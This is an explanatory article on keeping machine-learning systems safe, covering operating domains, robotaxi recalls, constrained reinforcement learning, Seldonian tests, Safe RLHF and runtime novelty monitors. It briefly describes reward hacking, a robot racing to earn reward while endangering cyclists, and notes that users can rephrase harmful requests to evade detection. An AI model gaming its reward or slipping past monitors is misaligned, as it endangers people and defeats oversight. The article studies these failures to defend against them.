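# Keeping machine-learning systems within safe operating conditions, and learning from adverse events

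## What are safe operating conditions for a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. A machine-learning system is a trained model together with the sensors, ordinary software, people and rules around it. Examples include a driverless taxi and a hospital program that reads X-rays. Developers test such a system in some conditions, and people then use it in others. Aircraft engineers face the same problem, but control theory lets them validate a design and show that its chance of failure is extremely low. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that modern machine learning has no comparable guarantees.

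A system's operating conditions are the surroundings and inputs for which its developers have shown it to be safe. For a vehicle, these include types of road, weather, time of day and speed. Engineers call a formal statement of these conditions the operational design domain, though they do not all use the term in the same way. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the domain in a draft UN rule as the specific conditions under which the system is intended to operate. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) at one point equates it with whatever the training data cover. The difference matters because a manufacturer can intend a system for conditions in which it was never tested, and can test it in conditions for which there is little training data.

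A behaviour limit is a state the system must not enter or an action it must not take, whatever the conditions. A system can break a limit without leaving its operating conditions. Driverless taxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. School buses are ordinary traffic on a city street, so the taxis were presumably driving in conditions Waymo intended them for.

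The reverse happened in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when a Waymo car drove into a flooded lane during extreme weather. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the car was empty and nobody was injured. The car had left the conditions in which it had been shown to be safe, but it had kept to the limit that it must not hurt people. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo narrowed those conditions the same day, with new weather-related controls and changes to its maps. Whether an event like this also breaches a limit depends partly on which limits the designers write down, and this one would have done so if the list had included "never drive into standing water".

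### A rover and a software agent

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on example data. A large neural network has millions or billions of these numbers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "pedestrian" for a camera image, and it usually trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns by trial and error. It tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The trained model can serve as a controller, the component that turns what a system observes into its next action, such as a steering angle. Engineers also design controllers by hand.

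A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It may open files, run commands and send requests over a network.

Two imaginary systems illustrate these terms. One is a wheeled rover that carries parts across a factory yard. A classifier picks out obstacles in its camera image, and a learned controller steers. Its developers have tested it on dry, level ground in daylight. Its behaviour limit is that it must not hit an obstacle. Rewarding it only for arriving quickly would be a poor way to train it. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, describes how a sidewalk robot with that objective might race along and endanger cyclists, because the objective leaves out speed limits and other traffic. Earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

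The other system is a software agent with access to a company's files and a network. It must not delete files unrelated to its task or send data to machines it has no permission to contact. These limits are easy to state, but the agent's operating conditions are harder to specify than dry ground and daylight, because it may receive almost any request in almost any wording. The National Academies observe that for models trained on very broad data, only the training or test data define the range of environments, and they do so implicitly.

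### Why safety belongs to the whole system

A model can injure someone only when its output moves a machine or when a person acts on that output, as when a doctor follows a program's advice on a radiation dose. *Safety* concludes that developers cannot establish safety by studying the model alone, and illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Making a classifier more accurate is like thickening the walls, in that mistakes become rarer but each one does as much damage as before.

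The National Academies give a sense of how far accuracy alone falls short of safety-critical standards. The best image classifier they cite is right 97.0 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher. The comparison is rough, since the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and a mislabelled photograph is not equivalent to a crash. But even a classifier that erred once in ten thousand pictures would miss the baseline by a factor of a hundred thousand. The rest of the system has to provide the remaining safety, for example through radar and laser sensors that still work when the camera fails.

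People are part of that system too. An operator can lose track of the situation, and a passenger can accidentally block a sensor. A system can also become unsafe without malfunctioning. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, an international road-vehicle standard that addresses systems that operate as intended but encounter a situation beyond their capabilities.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adopts the philosopher Niklas Möller's definition of safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the probabilities, which someone could remedy in principle but perhaps not in practice. The rover's developers can calculate the risk of skidding on gravel if they know how often it skids there, but they can't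 do the same for ice if it has never driven on ice.

Ordinary training deals with risk only. Write h for the model, X for an input, Y for the right answer and L for the loss. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss,

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

but nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y. Training therefore minimises the average loss over m examples,

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Varshney and Alemzadeh identify several ways a low average can mislead. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use. Some kinds of input may be rare among the examples, and the output for those inputs then depends on assumptions built into the model. A system also handles a finite number of cases, and a good long-run average guarantees little about the results for a handful of patients. Finally, L measures how far a prediction is from the truth, not how severe an injury is.

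The definition covers only outcomes bad enough to count as harm, and there is no agreement on how bad that is. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude the loss of an email to a spam filter because any harm is delayed and hypothetical. The National Academies consider only physical harm to people, property and the environment, and did not focus on purely software systems such as chatbots. *Safety* also counts stress and financial loss as harm. This broader definition suits the software agent better, since the agent could destroy a company's records without doing physical damage. The agent also fits poorly with the 2016 paper's observation that applications with less severe outcomes tend to have less uncertainty because of their huge training sets. A language model has a huge training set, but an agent built on one can still do expensive damage in a situation nobody foresaw.

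### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Testers can check a conventional component against its written specification. The National Academies explain that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Developers have to assume that an input between known examples will get an answer between the known answers, but some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. A system can also learn the wrong pattern from its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A test set in which the bears also appeared in snow would not have exposed the fault.

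Even a good set of examples can differ from what the system meets in use. This difference is called distribution shift, and the National Academies trace it to three causes:

- The training data cover part of the intended domain poorly, and the system enters that part. A model trained on stop signs in fair conditions has difficulty with signs photographed in harsh ones.
- The training data come from a simulator. Developers often need one for situations that are rare and dangerous to stage, but simulated scenes differ from real ones.
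- The mix of cases changes. Training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so errors rise when those cases become common. A medical-imaging system trained at a university hospital can run into this at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

Poor coverage and an unrealistic simulator are faults already present at release, and more or better data could reduce them. But the mix of cases may change after release, and testers cannot sample that change in advance.

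A system may also meet things that did not exist, or that nobody had thought of, when testing ended. The National Academies call a setting an open world if a system will meet novel objects and events there even while it stays inside its domain. Public roads are an obvious example. Roadworks are common, but crews keep setting them up in new places and arrangements. Geo News reported that in June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had issued two more recalls on a single day, covering all 4,488 of its cars, after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped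 for police hand signals.

A system in an open world therefore needs what the National Academies call an outer loop, in which the system detects novelties and its developers collect data on them and retrain it. The detectors also make errors, and developers can estimate how often by holding back some known novelties for testing. This estimate is valid only if the test novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

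Testing is still useful. The committee favours dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway, each with its own accuracy target. A separate team gathers the data for verification. Measuring accuracy for each scenario exposes weaknesses that an overall average would hide, but the catalogue cannot include scenarios that no one thought of.

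### Four classes of safety measure

Engineers in older fields do not rely on testing alone either. Varshney and Alemzadeh take four categories of safety measures from Möller and Hansson and find a machine-learning counterpart for each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to stop hydrogen from igniting. In machine learning, the equivalent is a model simple enough for people to read, with inputs that have a causal connection to the outcome. At IBM, Varshney and colleagues built a model to predict which employees would resign. Because it consisted of readable rules, they noticed that some predictions depended on contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM had acquired their company, a pattern that would not hold in future. A model designed this way may be somewhat less accurate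 on standard tests. Adding an explanation to a complex model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

Safety reserves are the margin between the load a structure is built for and the load at which it fails. In machine learning the margin guards against an unknown, θ, such as which population the users will come from. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of model h for a given θ, and R\*(θ) the lowest risk achievable if θ were known. Developers then choose the h that makes the worst shortfall,

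max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)],

as small as possible. The chosen model may do slightly worse in the expected case in exchange for never being far from the best in any case considered. The margin extends only to values of θ that the developers thought to include.

A fuse and a train's dead man's switch are examples of safe failure, in which the machine stops doing its job but stays safe. A classifier can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. It usually does this when an input is close to the boundary between two categories, where the model is least confident. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little in regions with few training examples, so a rare combination of features should always go to a person. When decisions take milliseconds, a person can't step in, so the system needs an automatic way to stop. A rover, for example,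 might have a simpler, trusted controller that takes over and brakes.

Procedural safeguards, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings, lie outside the core design. For machine learning, the paper adds publishing data, which lets outsiders look for hazards, and using software that warns inexperienced users when they are about to set up a model badly.

For the two imaginary systems, the measures might look like this:

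| Class of measure | Rover | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A motor too weak to exceed walking pace | No network connection for tasks that do not need one |
| Safety reserves | Braking distances calculated for wet ground, though the yard is normally dry | A cap on requests well below what would overload a server |
| Safe failure | Brakes that close when the power fails | A halt and a handover to a person when an instruction is unclear |
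| Procedural safeguards | A daily inspection of the sensors | A person's approval for every deletion |

### From a limit to a restored system

Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to keep learning after release. According to Sidley, the draft UN rule requires them to monitor automated vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use the lessons to refine their account of the hazards. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

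For any machine-learning system, the work can be divided into eight steps:

1. Limit. Developers state the operating conditions and behaviour limits, and train the model to respect them as far as training can.
2. Detect. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in use, signals when the system violates a condition or limit or is about to.
3. Intervene. A backup controller takes over, or the system resorts to its fallback, such as stopping, declining to answer or handing over to a person.
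4. Record. The operator preserves the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of steps the system took on the task. This applies to an adverse event, in which the system caused harm or crossed a behaviour limit, and to a near miss, which could easily have become one.
5. Diagnose. Investigators work out what happened and which parts of the system contributed, including the people and the rules.
6. Change. Developers retrain the model, correct the software around it or narrow the operating conditions.
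7. Test. They check that the fault is gone and look for regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.
8. Restore. The operator returns the changed system to service, or goes back to an earlier version, a rollback, if the change has not worked.

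## Can a model be trained to respect limits?

Developers could subtract a fixed penalty from the rover's reward for every collision. If the penalty is too small, the rover gets more reward by driving fast and occasionally hitting something, but if it is too large, the rover may learn to stay parked. Nobody can tell in advance what collision rate a given penalty will produce, so the developers have to guess a penalty, train the rover, measure how often it collides and try again.

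Constrained reinforcement learning lets them state the rate directly. They keep a reward and a separate cost, such as the number of collisions on a trip, and set a limit d on the cost. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Let J(π) be the expected total reward under that policy and J_C(π) the expected total cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the problem as

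maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

and converts it into one without a separate constraint:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

Here λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and then adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed cost − d)),

where η is the step size. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, λ is 1 and η is 10. The rover completes a batch of trips and averages 0.03 collisions. The excess is 0.02, so λ rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, from 1 to 1.2, and each collision in the next batch takes a fifth more off the reward. If the rover then averages 0.005 collisions, λ falls to 1.15. With several limits, each has its own λ, as in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

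The method works fairly well in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards but broke the safety limits. Algorithms with an adjustable λ kept to the limits more consistently than a rival method that restricts how far each update can change the policy.

Still, λ adds up past errors, so it lags behind the rover's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a λ that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. Training can swing between the two. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) damps these swings by making λ respond to the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated error. *Value constrained model-free continuous control*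 (2019) points out that a system also usually breaks the limit at the start of training, because it hasn't learned the task yet. The rover should therefore do its early learning in a simulator or among foam blocks.

The update rule does give a guarantee, which *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) works out. Each update adds η times the excess cost to λ, and the floor at zero can only leave λ higher. Over K updates, the average excess is therefore at most

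(final λ − initial λ) / (ηK).

If λ goes from 1 to 3 over 1,000 updates with η at 10, the rover has exceeded its limit by an average of at most 0.0002 collisions per trip. But that average covers all of training, so low collision rates later can offset high ones earlier. The proof does not bound the number of trips with a collision or show that the policy converges.

### Testing the finished model

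Before anyone uses the rover, its developers need to know about the policy they ended up with. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for this, which they called Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, that is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a permitted probability of failure, δ. An algorithm a, which turns data D into a trained model a(D), must then satisfy

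Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

To meet this requirement, the algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, because results on the data used to choose the model would be too favourable. The test calculates an upper bound on the undesirable behaviour at the chosen level of confidence. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

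Hoeffding's inequality is one way to calculate the bound. For an observed violation rate p̂ in n independent cases, the upper bound is

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the limit is 0.05, the required confidence is 95 per cent and the candidate violates the rule in 3 per cent of test cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 0.039 and the bound about 0.069, so the candidate fails even though its observed rate is below the limit. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 0.012 and the bound about 0.042, so it passes. It needs roughly 3,750 cases to pass. A developer can't keep testing new candidates on the same data until one passes, because one would eventually pass by luck.

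A Seldonian algorithm must be able to return no solution. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which presents an earlier version of the framework, explains that with too little data, it may be impossible for any algorithm to meet the requirement and still produce a model. The user can then keep whatever was making the decisions before, but this doesn't help where no earlier system exists and someone has to decide anyway. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the definition, so it matters how often a Seldonian algorithm returns something useful.

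Thomas and colleagues tested this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a summary of the research, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05 points, as they were required to do with roughly 95 per cent probability. In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one. The Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy but needed a reasonable amount of data to return a solution.

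The third experiment is closer to physical safety. The researchers used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, and required that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this requirement, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The comparison shows that a penalty alone doesn't ensure that a model respects a limit. However, the experiment doesn't compare the framework with constrained reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm had no adjustable λ. Thomas and colleagues call the experiment a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is ready for patients.

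### Separate scores for help and harm

A language model that answers every request will sometimes help with a crime, but refusing anything doubtful would make it of little use. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness hides the trade-off between them. Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2023, therefore trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then maximises the average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier (λ) to keep the average cost below a threshold.

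Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test. Their method trains a candidate model against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, to improve its chances of passing, and then tests it on prompts held back from training. In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed exactly 10 per cent of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure about once in 24 attempts, so the result only just supports the claim. In single trials at five increasingly strict thresholds, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4, judging answers to 100 prompts, found the new method's more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, so the new method was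 not simply refusing more often.

Constrained training can also improve a model but leave it far from safe. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests language-model agents on clinical decisions, including when to refer a patient. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with a λ-based method made its diagnoses 11.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The model missed fewer of the referrals it should have made, but it still missed 82.1 per cent of them.

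### A limit on the average and a limit on every action

Under its behaviour limit, the rover must not hit an obstacle. A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip on average is much weaker. If the rover serves 100 routes equally often, it can meet that limit while hitting the same post on every trip along one route, provided it has no collisions on the other 99. A Seldonian test of the average would also accept this. The test's 95 per cent confidence refers to the chance of returning an acceptable model, and a model that passes with a violation rate of 4 per cent will still break the rule 40,000 times in a million cases.

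In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for offsetting unsafe answers with very safe ones. In Safe RLHF, an answer is unsafe if its cost is above zero, and very safe answers have negative costs. A model that gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5 averages −2.5, so it meets the limit although half its answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. The average can then reach zero only if no answer is unsafe, and the penalty weight λ can rise but never fall.

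This made more answers safe, but not all of them. According to the cost model used in training, 96.08 per cent of the new model's answers were safe, compared with 90.58 per cent for Safe RLHF. In GPT-4's evaluation, which used a largely different set of prompts, the figures were 72.03 and 51.16 per cent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model with no unsafe answers may be impossible, because it would mean searching an enormous space of possible responses.

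An average also hides rare, severe harms. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the whole range of harm, in effect ranking the old and new models' answers from least to most harmful and comparing them rank by rank. Training requires the new model's improvements, added up over the ranks, to reach a set amount. The trained models gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and stayed competitive on helpfulness. But the total leaves out any rank where the new model is worse, so, as the researchers note, a high total does not guarantee improvement at every rank. Developers can give the worst ranks more weight, which makes very harmful answers less likely but does not rule them out. Enforcing a limit on every action requires a check on each action before it takes effect.

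### When the cost measure is wrong

In constrained training, the average cost determines whether the penalty weight λ rises or falls, and the policy learns what to avoid from the cost assigned to each action. An error in either can make the limit ineffective.

Suppose a bumper switch counts a rover's collisions, while a learned predictor estimates which actions will cause one. If the predictor does not recognise glass doors, the rover keeps hitting them and λ keeps rising, but λ multiplied by zero predicted collisions is still zero. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* constructs such a problem with a single step, in which λ grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe.

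A measure can also rank actions well but get the overall level wrong. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small image-and-text model under two 10 per cent limits, one on helping with harmful requests and the other on refusing harmless ones. If a scorer overstates a rate by b and the penalty weight λ settles, the true rate ends up at d − b instead of the limit d. Han's scorer put refusals at 18 per cent, above the limit, on responses where labels gave 2 per cent. The λ for refusals therefore kept rising, which discouraged the model from refusing and worked against the limit on harm.

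Standard versions of GRPO, the training algorithm, also cancel out increases in λ. They divide the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt by the spread of those rewards, and a larger λ increases both in the same proportion. In runs with this fault, λ rose above 3, but the harm rate ended at 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent with no limit.

After Han corrected both faults, harm fell to 4.8 per cent on 1,037 adversarial prompts held back from training. Correcting the scorer took only about 200 labelled answers per question. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks used in neither training nor correction, harm fell from 28.9 to 12.8 per cent, still above the 10 per cent limit. This is one researcher's work on a 2-billion-parameter model, but the failure on HADES is what the theory would predict. The 2025 guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues likewise assumes no distribution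 shift between training and use, and users can break that assumption by rephrasing a harmful request to evade detection.

Some harms are missing from the measure. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour the user never considered. If the developers count only collisions, the rover can spill its load at every corner without raising λ. The reward can also conflict with the limit, since some training tasks reward the system only if it crosses the limit.

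### Why train for limits at all?

Supporters of constrained training can accept all this, because they do not need it to be the only safeguard. *Physical AI* argues that it leads the model to propose fewer unsafe actions, which reduces reliance on intervention while the system runs. Suppose the rover proposes a dangerous move on one trip in ten, and a backup controller misses one such move in a thousand. A dangerous move then gets through once in 10,000 trips. If training cuts the proposals to one trip in a hundred, a dangerous move gets through once in 100,000 trips. Fewer interruptions also make the rover more useful, and developers can penalise the model in later training whenever the backup has intervened.

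This calculation assumes that the backup is no worse at catching the dangerous moves that remain, but those may be the hardest to catch. Fog that makes the rover's learned controller unreliable can also hide the obstacle from the camera the backup uses.

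## How can a system detect that it has left its operating conditions?

If fog can blind both the rover's learned controller and its backup, a separate component, called a runtime monitor, has to detect the fog. But "outside the operating conditions" can mean several things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between conditions outside the stated range, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that the model gets wrong. These overlap only partly. For example, the rover might cross the yard safely in light mist that its developers never approved, or misread an ordinary crate on a dry day.

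### Checking the stated conditions

The most direct method is to set a permitted range for each condition and check measurements against it. For an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera, Dario and colleagues required a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach, a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way, and similar ranges for four other angles. Their monitor rejects an image if any value falls outside its range. Engineers can read, verify and certify such rules.

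*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses driverless lorries as its example, divides the claim that such a check works into two parts. The vehicle must measure each condition correctly and then compare the measurements with the permitted values. The comparison is easy, so most of the difficulty lies in the measurement.

Sharp thresholds can also make a system switch rapidly in and out of its operating domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that leaves its domain whenever network delay exceeds 250 milliseconds, and so keeps switching if the delay hovers around that value. Engineers can reduce the switching with two thresholds, for example by declaring an exit at 250 milliseconds and a return only below 200. An unnoticed exit is worse, because if a fault then occurs, whether the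 vehicle can still stop safely may depend on luck.

A direct check covers only the conditions that someone listed and the system can measure. The runway system's stated conditions included clear daylight and no fog, but its images came without weather data, so the monitor checked only position and angle. It would have accepted a badly blurred image if both were within range.

The National Academies object more generally that a detector can make errors because the components it depends on do. A car approved only for freeways, daylight and good weather could get its position from GPS, but it would need error-prone computer vision to judge the light and look for fog. The errors may also come when detection matters most, because whatever degrades the camera's view of the road can degrade its view of the weather.

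Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, may not reliably detect poor camera visibility in time to warn the driver. Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software to detect when visibility was poor. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, escalated an investigation into 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA was concerned that the software had failed to detect glare or dust, or had warned drivers only immediately before a crash. The regulator had reports of nine incidents, one fatal. In many of the crashes it reviewed, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

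Tesla's analysis found that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine incidents. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these reports, because they leave out the occasions when the detector worked. The crash count may also be too low. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's view that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

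### Scoring how unfamiliar an input looks

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A location check would keep the car away from such a sign. A rare European sign missing from the training data is still inside those conditions, so a monitor has to compare it with the training data to recognize it as unfamiliar.

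Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) of every training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if any of the four values is beyond a set cutoff, such as the one that marks off the most extreme 1 per cent of training values. It rejected nearly every image with added noise. In the thickest simulated fog it rejected about 95 per cent of images, although the model still handled 71 per cent of them correctly. Measurements this simple are unlikely to reveal a strange object in an ordinary, well-lit scene.

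Most novelty scores therefore come from the model. A classifier gives each category a probability, and the simplest score is the highest of these. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass and the other 5 per cent cause false alarms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this score and three similar ones on 14 image models. On average, more than 60 per cent of novel images also passed. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports averages of 53 to 60 per cent for three such scores.

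Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules will not fix this. A low probability means that the model is unsure which known category to choose, not that the input falls outside all of them. A model trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise instruments in human gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79 per cent when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94 per cent when it gave the same label to robotic instruments in operations on pigs' kidneys.

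Other scores use the model's internal features, the list of numbers that a network calculates from an image just before it chooses a category. Write e(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of category c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features normally vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

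If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations from the average and scores 9. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which developers can again set from familiar inputs.

This works only if the features record what makes the new object different, which the National Academies doubt. They call deep networks "lazy" because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If a new object differs from known ones in a way that never varied or mattered in training, its features can look normal.

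Li and colleagues trained a model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave a randomly chosen dog image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar image 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats. Gutbrod and colleagues likewise found that some detectors struggled with smoke in surgical images, probably because a model can classify instruments without encoding much about smoke in the background.

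More varied training data improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the lowest error any detector could achieve with a given set of features. They did this by training a separate classifier on both familiar and novel images, which a real monitor could not do. On a difficult test, this error was above 5 per cent even with features from the largest model they tried. Real detectors did worse still, because their designers could not know in advance which features to use. The features that best revealed one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect.

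Developers can also add an "anything else" category and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this for a model that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The model then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but failed to do so for hamsters.

Benchmark rankings are a poor guide to which detector to use. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Scores based on a model's outputs tend to do better on everyday photographs, but scores based on its features did better on these medical images. On the harder medical cases, the score that uses the model's highest predicted probability averaged 53 per cent, close to guessing, while the best detector averaged 96 per cent. But that detector had used examples of novel data to set its weights, and it relied heavily on differences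 in equipment and image style. It did much worse when the scanner stayed the same and only the type of cell changed. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) retunes detectors for each benchmark because most detectors were developed on natural images.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the rover estimates its distance from the nearest obstacle, and its developers want a range that contains the true distance at least 90 per cent of the time. They collect 99 calibration cases not used in training and score each one by the gap between the estimated and true distance.

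*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets the threshold at the score in position ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ in ascending order, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the target error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here 99 × 0.9 is 89.1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 40 centimetres and the rover estimates 5 metres, the range is 4.6 to 5.4 metres.

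The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90 and not exceeding the threshold.

Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the rover's errors double at dusk. An error then stays within 40 centimetres only if it would have been within 20 in daylight. If 60 of the 99 calibration errors were that small, the range contains the true distance only about 60 per cent of the time. The range is as wide as before, so the rover's output doesn't show the change.

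*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports tests of a kidney-disease model on patients from another hospital population. Coverage, the share of cases in which the model's set of possible diagnoses contains the right one, fell from 97 per cent on the original data to between 22 and 25 per cent, against a target of 90. One version of the model still gave a single confident diagnosis for every patient, and about three-quarters of these were wrong. The study recommends using falling coverage as a warning that the data have shifted. The warning is clear, but hospitals can calculate coverage only after they know the true diagnoses.

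Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, like the limit on the rover's collisions in constrained training. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it does not extend to subgroups, so coverage on gravel could be well below 90 per cent.

Gibbs and Candès deal with shift by adjusting the error rate used to calculate the threshold after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

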